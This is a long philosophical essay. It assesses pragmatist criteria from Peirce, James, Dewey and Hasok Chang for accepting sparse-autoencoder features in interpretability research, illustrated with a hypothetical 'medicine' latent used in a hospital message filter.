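# Pragmatist criteria for accepting neural network features by their usefulness

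## Features and what it means to accept one

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers describe the network's internal activity in terms of features, which are components of that activity that they pick out and give a meaning, such as "this text is in Arabic". No one has a list of the features that a large network really uses, so researchers can't check a proposed feature against one. A pragmatist criterion judges a feature by whether it helps people predict the network's behaviour, detect something in its inputs, steer its outputs, debug it or discover something they did not know. The idea goes back to the American pragmatists Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, and the philosopher of science Hasok Chang has given it a recent form. Assessing such a criterion requires some understanding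 of how researchers find features and what they commit themselves to when they accept one.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each alter it. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. A list of n numbers can be treated as a point x in n-dimensional space, where n is in the thousands for a large model. A direction d in that space is a pattern across the n numbers, and x can contain more or less of that pattern. Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. The amount of "Arabic" in a text, for example, would show up as how far x extends along one direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the field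 and finds support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond to directions. It also cites work that refutes, for some models, the strong version, in which all concepts do.

A probe finds a direction from labelled examples. To build one for medicine, a researcher collects activations from texts that people have marked as medical or not, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the medical texts and negative for the rest. Probing only reads the activations, while steering changes them. To steer, the researcher replaces x with x + αd while the model is running, where α sets the strength, and observes what the model writes. Ablation removes a feature's contribution from x and measures what changes.

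The word "feature" has no settled use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by it: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork causally tied to some behaviour). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace a second ambiguity to a distinction familiar to philosophers of mind. "Feature" can mean either the component inside the model (the vehicle) or the property of the input that the component stands for (its content). The distinction matters because researchers can be right about the component and wrong about what it stands for.

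### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make poor features, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In slightly simplified notation, the standard form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give is:

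encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The encoder multiplies the n numbers of x by a matrix E, adds constants b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. This yields m numbers f₁, …, fₘ, with m usually much larger than n. Each belongs to one latent, an entry in the dictionary. Column i of the matrix D is the direction dᵢ of latent i. The decoder's output x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its fᵢ, plus constants c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation x and x̂. The second is a penalty S that grows as more latents are active or as their activity gets stronger, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and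 keep only the k largest values of f.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular underlying structure. It also doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment that replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. For this reason, a careful ablation subtracts the single term fᵢdᵢ from the original x. If the researcher swaps in the edited reconstruction instead, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to capture, and the measured effect combines that loss of information with the removal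 of the feature.

A latent starts out as an unlabeled number in a list. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. They can then score the label by testing whether a language model can use it to predict which new passages activate the latent. This procedure takes little effort, but it goes wrong in known ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators gave the same direction quite different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from, and they warn that even arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that separated Italian from non-Italian concepts almost perfectly (a score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance),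 although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### A latent labelled "text about medicine"

Consider a hypothetical latent whose strongest passages come from clinical trial reports, drug leaflets and a pathology textbook. The labeller writes "text about medicine". But the passages share other properties. They are all in a formal register, and they are all full of vocabulary derived from Latin. Either property would explain the latent's activity on those passages as well as the subject matter does. The three readings come apart on other texts:

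| Text | "Text about medicine" | "Formal register" | "Latin-derived vocabulary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial report | active | active | active |
| Chatty forum post about a child who threw up all night | active | silent | silent |
| Formal letter of condolence in short, plain words | silent | active | silent |
| Gardeners joking about plants by their species names | silent | silent | active |

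Lamsiyah and colleagues require this kind of test. They count a label as well supported only if it survives testing on "hard negatives", texts that resemble the target but lack the property in the label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with real latents, which can separate reasoning from other text while detecting little more than a token such as "wait". Steering with such a latent makes the model write "wait" more often, which may look like more reasoning even if it isn't.

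### Why there is no answer key

If the forum post activates the latent and the other two test texts do not, "medicine" is the best of the three labels, but it is still unclear whether the latent is one of the model's own units or an artefact of the dictionary. Researchers can look up the answer for a toy network whose weights they wrote by hand, but training set a language model's weights, and no one wrote down what they are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how odd this situation is, since researchers can read every number in the network exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly. They lack a fact about which description of the numbers matches the computation, and a better instrument would not supply it.

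The SAE loss cannot establish that fact, because quite different dictionaries can do well on it. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. Both can reconstruct the activations, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent dictionary. If blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the latents' activities, the penalty for each blue square is 2 with the six-latent dictionary and √2, about 1.41, with the nine-latent one. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

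Chance in training also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. They also labelled the latents of two smaller dictionaries, of about 32,000 latents each, and some latents without a close counterpart had good labels. One label, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1, although the latent's nearest match in the second dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

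Later work found more stability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the older and smaller GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The two figures don't directly conflict, because Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller models and dictionaries, and they used a stricter rule for matching latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the latents that fail to reappear each contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. As a group, these latents span much the same region of the space from run to run, and the runs differ mostly in how they divide it.

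Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one right dictionary after all. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a well-behaved set of M, and that the texts are varied enough. They then prove that no rival dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than K active latents at a time, and that any rival with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least twice K. The "blue square" dictionary does not refute this. If every blue square is equally blue and equally square, the texts are not varied enough, and once the two amounts vary independently, no single direction fits them all. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption of variety, and Peng and colleagues are clear that it does not show that such "atoms" exist. Their evidence for atoms comes from two embedding models,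 which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. In these models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 latents.

That is good evidence of stable structure in the activations of those models, but it doesn't show whether a model's later layers use that structure.

### The usefulness claim and the mechanism claim

Calling the medicine latent a good feature can mean either of two things. The usefulness claim is that someone can do a stated task with it, such as picking out medical questions from a chatbot's traffic more accurately than a baseline (a simpler method for the same task). The task is often a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that no one can test directly. The mechanism claim is that the model itself uses the latent in its computation, and uses it to represent medicine. Researchers who ask whether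 a feature is "true" or "real" usually mean the mechanism claim.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophical work, set three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe could detect it. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it when the input lacks the property should make the model treat the input as having it. These conditions are demanding, but meeting them does not establish which reading is correct. Ablating the medicine latent might well damage the model's answers to medical exam questions under any of the three readings, because exam questions are also formal and Latinate. The experimenter again has to choose texts that separate the readings.

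A feature can be useful for controlling a model without being part of the mechanism the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an example published by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, in which a direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept, but nothing later in the network used it. The other could affect the output but was inactive when the model ran normally. Intervening along the direction carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the model's answer through a path the model had not been using. The intervention therefore controlled the answer without revealing how the model normally produced it. A feature can also be part of the mechanism but appear useless for control. A model may compute a property along several redundant paths, in which case ablating a latent it uses changes nothing.

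### Realism, instrumentalism and acceptance

A realist about features holds that there is a fact about which variables a network computes with, and that interpretability succeeds when it finds them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view and compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. Realism can be selective. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes structural realists about science, who believe in the relations a theory describes but stay sceptical about its entities. A similar position looks attractive for SAEs given what Gerasimov and colleagues found, since one could believe in the region that the unstable latents span without believing in any of those latents.

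An instrumentalist denies that we can learn what lies behind the observations from a theory's success. On this view a dictionary of latents is a tool for summarising activations, and "does the model really have a medicine feature?" is a bad or at least idle question. Paulo and Belrose come close to this view when they recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, though they remain undecided on whether a canonical set exists. Williams and colleagues also want to judge decompositions by the understanding, prediction and intervention they support, but they are better described as pluralists, because they think mechanisms exist at several levels, with no level privileged.

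Two philosophers give reasons to think that someone can rely on a feature without believing in it. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), held that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Acceptance also involves a commitment to work within the theory, which a scientist can make while staying agnostic about its unobservable entities. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished acceptance from belief differently. For him, belief is a largely involuntary disposition to feel that something is true. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think, and people can adopt it for one purpose and decline it for another.

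Both accounts fit interpretability work quite well. An engineer can accept "this latent marks medical text" as a premise in building a filter, refuse it as a premise in a paper on how the model reasons about disease, and have no settled belief either way. But if activations and outputs count as observable, even the modest belief that van Fraassen requires extends to texts on which no one has yet checked the latent, such as the forum post.

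The pragmatist and the instrumentalist might accept the same latent for the same filter and still disagree about what questions remain. Once the filter works, the instrumentalist no longer cares whether the label is true, while the pragmatist still does and ties its truth to practice. If "medicine" and "formal register" are different claims, people who act on them should expect different results in some situation, and the true claim is roughly the one that would keep holding up as people relied on it. A pragmatist therefore has a reason to try the forum post even while the filter is doing well, and can also take the mechanism claim seriously, provided someone can say what would go differently for a person who acted on it.

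## Peirce, James and Dewey on the practical test of an idea

In 1878 Charles Peirce published a rule for saying what a disagreement amounts to, such as one between two engineers over whether a latent means "medicine" or "formal register." Some thirty years later William James developed the rule into a theory of truth, and John Dewey then asked when an inquiry entitles people to assert something. The three would hold a feature to different standards, and none of them quite thought that whatever works is true, though critics often attribute that view to all three.

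### Peirce's maxim and the untested diamond

Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, distinguished three grades of clarity. People have the first when they can recognise ordinary examples of a concept, and the second when they can define it. They reach the third by listing the effects they expect the thing to have that could conceivably matter in practice. Peirce held that our conception of these effects is "the whole of our conception of the object", a rule philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim. It rests on his view that a belief is a habit of action. Two people who would act alike in every possible situation therefore hold the same belief, even if they word it differently.

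Peirce's simplest example is hardness. To call something hard is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it. He was scathing about a mechanics textbook whose author claimed to understand exactly what force does but not what it is. He thought that someone who knows all the effects of a force has nothing left to learn about it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* presents the maxim as a way of turning a statement into a list of conditionals. One conditional for "Vinegar is diluted acetic acid" is "if I dip litmus paper into it, the paper will turn red". The list explains what the statement means but doesn't establish whether it is true. Peirce ended his paper by warning that ideas "may be ever so clear without being true".

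Peirce also considered whether a diamond is hard if it forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anyone touches it. In 1878 he answered that calling it soft would not be false, only a clumsy way of arranging the facts. He later thought this was a mistake, and that the diamond was hard because it would have resisted scratching if someone had rubbed it. In *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905) he pointed out that a diamond's hardness goes together with its other properties, and that this stone's hardness was no less real because no one happened to test it. The encyclopedia describes the change as one from "will" to "would". His early conditionals state what will happen when someone runs the test, while the later ones state what would happen if someone did, and Peirce came to regard such "would-bes" as real features of the world.

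Peirce's correction matters for neural networks. Suppose a company deletes a model's weights before anyone has run the forum post about the sick child through it. On Peirce's 1878 view, whether the latent would have responded is a matter of wording. On his 1905 view, there is a fact about it, and that fact is more definite than most facts about what would have happened, because the weights and the text determine every activation by arithmetic.

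### "This latent represents medicine" as a list of conditionals

Most of the conditionals that make up the medicine label concern what would happen if a researcher did something to the model. Five of them are below, with what the researcher would expect under each of the three readings.

| If a researcher were to … | "Medicine" | "Formal register" | "Latin-derived vocabulary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| run a clinical trial report through the model | the latent would be active | active | active |
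| run the chatty post about the sick child | active | silent | silent |
| ablate the latent on a formally worded exam question about a drug | the answer would get worse | it might well get worse | it might well get worse |
| ablate the latent on the chatty post | advice about the child would get worse | nothing would change | nothing would change |
| add the latent's direction while the model chats about a holiday | illness or treatment would come up, in the same chatty style | the style would stiffen, but the topic would stay the same | longer, Latinate words would appear, but the topic would stay the same |

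The clinical report and the exam question don't separate the three readings, though a researcher who already believed the label would think of tests like these first. The chatty post separates the medical reading from its two rivals. Ablating the latent on that post is a stricter test, because both rivals imply that the latent is inactive there and that removing it would change nothing. If the advice does get worse, the latent was active on the post and something later in the network depended on it. The holiday test is the only one of the five that separates all three readings. It is also the easiest to misread, since steering can push a signal down a path that the model doesn't normally use, as in the example from Makelov and colleagues. A good steering result is more convincing alongside a good ablation result.

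An engineer who only wants a filter can ignore the last three rows of the table, and needs the first two only for the kinds of text the filter will process. Supporting the mechanism claim takes every row and further evidence. Under the maxim, that claim is not idle metaphysics, because someone who thinks the model itself uses the latent to represent medicine expects different experimental results from someone who doesn't.

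Other disputes are idle. "Text about medicine" and "text about diagnosing and treating illness" may well give the same list of conditionals, which would leave no basis for choosing between them. In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), James illustrated such disputes with an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, in which two people argue over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. The dispute over dictionaries of colours and shapes might also be idle. A researcher who thinks that the model represents colour and shape separately can predict that replacing blue with red in the activations would not change the model's answers about shape. Unless a researcher who believes in "blue square" latents can name an intervention that would come out differently, the two disagree only about how to describe the model.

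Using the list as a test has two difficulties. First, each conditional holds only if other things are equal. For instance, redundant paths could leave the advice intact after ablation even though the label is right. The researcher can then add a clause ("if the other paths were also blocked"), but enough of these clauses can rescue a bad label, so each one should lower confidence in the label unless someone tests it separately. Second, the list never ends, because Peirce counted every conceivable practical effect, and no one can run more than a small sample of the experiments.

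### Truth as what inquiry would settle on

Peirce applied his maxim to the word "true" as well. He noticed that scientists measured the speed of light in different ways, some from the transits of Venus, some from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others with the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they move closer together as each scientist improves the method. On this model, Peirce defined the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end, and the real as what that opinion represents.

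Peirce allowed that people might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but he held that this wouldn't make it true, because investigation carried far enough would lead elsewhere. He defined the real as whatever has its character regardless of what anyone thinks about it. He called a true proposition "a representation of the real as it really is" in a manuscript line quoted in Syndicate's *Peirce on Realism and Idealism*. One objection is that some facts, such as the contents of lost books, are gone for good. Peirce replied that no one can know of any meaningful question that enough investigation would fail to answer, and pointed out that people had only recently learned what the stars are made of. His reply is more a hope than an argument, and he himself spoke of the "cheerful hope" of scientists.

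The methods for measuring light depend on different physics, so they are unlikely to agree because of a shared mistake. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same loss are not independent in this way. If both contain a "blue square" latent, the sparsity penalty may have produced it each time. Evidence closer to Peirce's standard would be an SAE, a probe trained on labelled examples and an ablation experiment all leading researchers to the same component. The latents that Paulo and Belrose could not find again in a second training run do badly by this standard, since even repeating the same method did not recover them. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be much the same from run to run does better. Both results are provisional, though, because Peirce's definition refers to where inquiry would end up, and researchers have been training SAEs on language models for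 only a few years.

### James on verification and fit

James used "pragmatism" for both a method of clarifying disputes, which he credited to Peirce, and a theory of truth, which went further. He set out the theory in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, another lecture in his book *Pragmatism* (1907). He accepted the dictionary definition of a true idea as one that agrees with reality, but he disputed that agreeing means copying. Someone who looks at a clock has a fair copy of its face in mind but, unless they are a clockmaker, almost no copy of its works. Their idea of the works can still be true, because it guides them well in dealing with the clock. For James, an idea agrees with a thing if it leads people to that thing, or lets them handle it better than an idea that disagreed with it would. True ideas are the ones that people can verify in this way.

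No one has verified most of the truths that people live by. James's lecture audience relied on the clock without opening it, and he compared this to credit. Beliefs pass from person to person like banknotes, as long as no one refuses them and someone has verified some of them directly. This works partly because things come in kinds, so checking one specimen covers others like it. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on such credit, since they check only a fraction of the labels in a large dictionary. James would accept that, but he would want to know whether the checked labels are of the same kind as the rest. That is doubtful when a latent that separates Italian from non-Italian concepts can have a label about the names of researchers.

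For James, an idea that "works" must be verified and must also disturb existing truths as little as possible. He applied the second requirement to belief in the Absolute, an all-embracing mind in which all evil is already overcome. Some philosophers of his time held this belief, and James found it attractive. It comforted people by letting them take what he called a moral holiday and stop worrying about the world for a while. To that extent he was willing to call it true, "in so far forth". But he did not hold it himself, because it came with a kind of logic he rejected and led him into paradoxes. Keeping only the moral holiday would have avoided the clash, but he thought people can't easily trim a hypothesis in this way.

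The label "medicine" has the same problem. An engineer may want only a filter, but the label also implies predictions about chatty posts, ablation and steering. Once a colleague's experiments contradict those predictions, the engineer can no longer keep the label just because the filter is good. They can still make a different and much narrower claim, that the latent picks out the messages they want.

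James's best-known formula is that the true is whatever proves itself "good in the way of belief". He meant good "in the long run and on the whole", since a belief that fits all experience so far may not fit the next. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, served people well for centuries, but James called it false absolutely and true only within the limits of their experience. Larry Laudan later used successful but false theories to argue against inferring truth from success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce held that there is one truth, while James and Dewey were pluralists. Peirce disliked James's version of his idea and renamed his own "pragmaticism", a word he considered "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

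### Dewey's warranted assertibility

Dewey gave his mature account in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938). An inquiry begins when people face an unsettled situation and don't know how to proceed. It succeeds if they change the situation into one where they do know. Its conclusion then has warranted assertibility, meaning that the inquirers are justified in asserting it and relying on it in their next inquiry. Later inquiry can remove this warrant. Dewey preferred this term to "belief", which suggests a state of mind, and to "knowledge", which suggests that the matter is closed. He kept the concept of truth, and in a footnote he called Peirce's definition of it the best he knew.

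Dewey held that a good consequence warrants an idea only if inquirers bring it about through operations that test the idea, and only if it resolves the problem that started the inquiry, which rules out welcome side effects.

On Dewey's account, a warrant belongs to a particular inquiry, and applying the conclusion to another problem takes more work. In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a chatbot for its staff and wants to send clinical questions to a version with extra safeguards. Its engineers sort the messages by the medicine latent, compare the results with those of a keyword list, and have a nurse check a sample. If the latent does better, they have a warrant for asserting that it picks out clinical questions among staff messages. They have no warrant for asserting that the model uses it to represent medicine, because they weren't trying to find that out and none of their operations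 tested it. Hasok Chang develops the same thought in his account of operational coherence, judging whole activities by whether they achieve their aims.

### Moore's and Russell's objections

The British philosopher G. E. Moore reviewed James's book in "Professor James' 'Pragmatism'" (1908). He argued that some true beliefs are useless and that no one can verify others, such as beliefs about trivial events that left no trace. He also argued that false beliefs can be useful. In one of his examples, a man misses his train because his watch is wrong, and the train then crashes, so his false belief about the time saves his life. Moore also objected that a belief's usefulness can change over time, so if truth were usefulness, the same belief about the same fact could be true one day and false the next.

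The hospital's engineers could easily hold a false but useful belief too. They chose the latent because they believed that it represents medicine, but suppose it actually responds to formal language. The filter would still sort messages well if staff write formally about clinical questions and chattily about parking, the canteen and swapping shifts. The false belief would then have led the engineers to a latent that works.

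James's phrase about the long run is a partial answer. If the hospital opens the chatbot to patients, who write like the parent of the sick child, the filter will start to miss clinical questions. But the hospital may never do this, and then the engineers' belief stays useful for as long as anyone acts on it.

Bertrand Russell raised a different problem in "Transatlantic 'Truth'" (1908). James's theory seems to require us to find out whether a belief's effects are good in order to tell whether it is true, and that is often the harder question. Russell thought it far easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has done good on the whole. He also accused pragmatists of confusing a criterion of truth with the meaning of "truth". A library catalogue is a good criterion of whether a book is in the library, but someone who says that the book is in the library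 doesn't mean that the catalogue lists it, even if the catalogue is perfect. Similarly, a researcher could accept performance on some benchmark as excellent evidence for a label and still mean something else by the label.

In 1907 James called it an "impudent slander" to say that pragmatists count anything pleasant as true, and Jackman, in *William James*, agrees that this common portrayal is unfair. James answered his critics at more length in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), where he wrote that satisfaction is necessary for truth but not sufficient, because the belief must also lead to the reality it is about. If that reality were missing, a pragmatist would call the belief false however satisfying it was. He replied to Russell that good consequences are the reason people form beliefs and care whether they are true. They do not define truth, and they are not mainly a sign of it.

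The reply to Moore is good, but it means James cannot judge a belief by its success alone. In the hospital case, the belief is about what the latent responds to. The engineers succeeded because messages reached the right place, and their success never brought them into contact with what the latent responds to. James can therefore call the belief false without waiting for the patients to arrive, but only by asking how the engineers succeeded, which he cannot learn from the success itself.

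Russell's first objection seems right about the kind of usefulness that James's theory needs. James tied truth to usefulness in the long run and on the whole. Counting a filter's errors is much easier than finding out how a model represents medicine, but the count covers only one task and the messages so far. To estimate how well the label would work on patients' messages, or in steering, the engineers would more or less have to find out what the latent responds to, and then they would know whether the label is true.

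### One task for one year

After a year, the hospital's filter has sorted 97 of every 100 staff messages correctly, and no one has tested the latent in any other way. Peirce, at least after 1905, would say that the label "medicine" is already true or false and that the year's results do very little to settle which. *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) quotes his remark that his maxim "says nothing of single experiments" and concerns only general kinds of experimental result. A hundred thousand messages from the same staff provide plenty of evidence about one kind of text but none about the chatty post. If the latent would not activate on that post, the label was false from the first day. Peirce would let the engineers assert the smaller claim that the latent picks out clinical questions in staff messages, because that claim implies only a short list of conditionals and they have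 tested most of them.

James would be more willing than Peirce to call the label true during the year, while the engineers are using it successfully on one task. For him the label is true in so far as it has guided them well, and beyond that they take it on trust. If patients arrive and the filter fails, he would agree with Peirce that the label had been false all along, since he held that later experience can show what was true earlier, even if no one could have known it at the time.

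If the hospital deletes the model at the end of the year, the latent is like Peirce's diamond, which burned up before anyone could test its hardness. Peirce would say that the label was still either right or wrong. James's answer is less clear. He believed that the hundredth decimal of π is fixed even if no one has worked it out, and an untested activation is similar. But he also said that calling an idea true before it is verified means only that people could verify it, and they can't once the model is deleted.

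Someone could run the model on the chatty post in a few minutes, while the model still exists. By Peirce's standard, the engineers should do this test, because the label "medicine" is partly a claim about its result. If they won't run it, they should withdraw the label. James valued having extra truths in stock for situations that might come up, so he would probably favour the test too. He would weigh it against other uses of the engineers' time, and it would become urgent once the hospital began to discuss giving patients access.

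## Chang's operational coherence as a standard for features

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, would start with what the hospital's engineers are doing when they run their filter, whereas Peirce and James asked what would make the label "medicine" true. He would then use that to work out what the engineers know, which of their statements are true, and which of the things they talk about are real. He developed this approach in several papers and most fully in the book *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). Like James, he distrusts the idea that truth is a copy of reality, but he says much more about what it takes for something to work.

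### Active knowledge and coherent activities

Chang thinks knowledge consists first of all in being able to do things, which he calls active knowledge, whereas philosophers in the analytic tradition usually treat knowledge as justified belief in true statements. Someone who can ride a bicycle or extract DNA from a cell has active knowledge. Beliefs contribute to such abilities, but people also need abilities to have beliefs. Acosta-Díaz, in a review of *Realism for Realistic People*, gives the example of knowing how to use a language.

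The basic unit in Chang's account is the epistemic activity. Chang (2016), in *Pragmatic Realism*, defines it as a set of mental or physical operations that people carry out, following discernible rules, in order to produce or improve knowledge in a particular way. Several activities form a system of practice when people carry them out together for some overall aim. El Mawas (2021), in *Probing 'operational coherence' in Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism*, uses DNA extraction to show how an activity's immediate purpose differs from the system's overall aim. The immediate purpose is to get DNA out of cell nuclei, but a laboratory may want the DNA for studying a gene or for making a vaccine, and no one could tell which by watching the extraction.

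Chang's central notion is operational coherence, which he described in 2016 as a harmonious fit between people's actions that lets them achieve their aims. His examples range from lighting a match to running the global positioning system, which combines many technologies with several abstract theories. Philosophers normally use "coherence" for a relation between statements that are consistent or support one another, and even a fictional story can be coherent in this sense. The coherence of an activity also depends on the world, because people who agree that a wet match is dry still can't light it.

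Coherence and success usually go together, though Chang came to distinguish them. El Mawas discusses a case in which someone strikes a match properly but a gust of wind spoils the attempt at the last instant, so the activity is coherent but fails. In a second case, lightning ignites a match that someone is merely holding, which achieves the aim without a coherent activity. Chang holds that a coherent activity succeeds, other things being equal, and that success is the main evidence of coherence. A filter that sorts messages well is therefore probably part of a coherent activity, but its success could be due to some accident in the messages.

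### Truth and reality defined through coherence

In 2016 Chang proposed that a statement is true, in a particular situation, if some coherent epistemic activity requires people to believe it. This excludes beliefs that people hold while they succeed but that contribute nothing to the success. To test whether a belief is necessary, one denies it and checks whether the activity can still achieve its aim. James Clerk Maxwell needed to believe in the ether, a supposed medium for light, to build the model that led him to his equations of electromagnetism. Physicists today can solve those equations while denying that the ether exists, so the belief is superfluous for solving them.

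Truth in this sense comes in degrees and has a scope. Nineteenth-century chemists relied on the statement that carbon has valency 4, meaning that a carbon atom can form four bonds. They used it to work out the structures of many molecules and to explain why chlorine could replace the hydrogen in methane in exactly four steps. For Chang, these successes constitute the statement's truth, but that truth was limited, because for a long time chemists could not use the statement to make sense of carbon monoxide.

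In the chapter *Truth* of his 2022 book, Chang says that a proposition is true to the extent that people can perform operationally coherent activities by relying on it. This definition is less demanding than his earlier one because it does not require that the activity would fail without the proposition.

Chang similarly defines reality by saying that we should consider an entity real if a coherent activity relies on its existence and on the basic properties by which we identify it. He took the idea partly from Ian Hacking's argument that scientists may believe in what they can manipulate, and he applied it to phlogiston in a 2017 talk, *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?* Chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston made things combustible, and that metals lost it when they turned into a rust-like powder called a calx. Joseph Priestley believed that inflammable air, now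 called hydrogen, was pure phlogiston. He predicted that heating a calx in this gas would restore the metal, and it did. Chang concludes that Priestley and his contemporaries should have counted phlogiston as real. He answers the objection that we know it isn't real by saying that people's grounds for calling anything real, including tables and cats, are of the same kind.

Many readers will think that this makes it too easy for something to count as real. But phlogiston had a stronger claim than the medicine label has, because Priestley used his belief in it to predict the result of a new experiment. The hospital's engineers have only used the latent to sort the kind of message they first tried it on.

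### Activist realism and several systems at once

Chang still calls himself a realist. In 2012 he advocated "active realism", a commitment to learn as much as possible about Reality, meaning nature as it is independently of any mind. By 2016 he thought that no one can say anything about Reality in that sense, and he wrote of his earlier formulation, "So I was talking nonsense." The 2022 chapter *Realism* advocates "activist realism", a commitment to learn as much as we can about realities, meaning things as people have conceptualised them. Chang's abstract for a 2022 conference talk on the book describes these realities as "mind-framed" but not "mind-controlled". Researchers can choose how to divide a network's activations into latents, for example, but not what happens when they ablate one.

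Chang wants ideals that change what people do. A virus test that never misses an infection is such an ideal, even if no one ever achieves it, because people know what would count as getting closer. He thinks absolute truth fails this standard because no one can say what to do to approach it. By the same standard, finding the features the model really uses is a poor ideal until someone says which experiments would count. A better ideal is finding a label that no text or ablation we can devise will contradict. Under Chang's activist realism, the engineers are also wrong to leave the chatty post about the sick child untested, because they are passing up an easy chance to learn something, even though the hospital's filter may be coherent as it stands.

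The same commitment leads Chang to pluralism, because people who want to learn as much as possible should keep several systems of practice going if they learn something from each. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roberto Torretti. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and physicists explain 530 arcseconds of the shift per century with Newton's theory and another 43 with general relativity. They combine the two figures although the theories give incompatible accounts of gravity. Similarly, researchers could keep both dictionaries of colours and shapes, one for changing a shape's colour and the other for finding blue squares, as long as each achieves its aim.

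### The temperature scale

Chang's earlier book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people learned to measure temperature when they had no true values to check a thermometer against. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms, so its degrees are equal only if that expansion is even. An experimenter could check this only by already knowing the temperatures. A second thermometer would not help, because it would depend on a similar assumption about another fluid.

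People trusted the first temperature instruments, which had no numbered scale, because the readings mostly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the instrument gives a single reading. People trusted the instrument over their hands, and so used it to correct the sense that had given them reason to trust it.

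A numbered scale also needed fixed points. Boiling water was a poor one because its temperature varied with the vessel and the amount of dissolved air. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which was steadier. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between fluids without assuming that any expands evenly. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed close together, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went on to define temperature through the theory of heat engines. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to estimate how far the air thermometer departed from the new definition.

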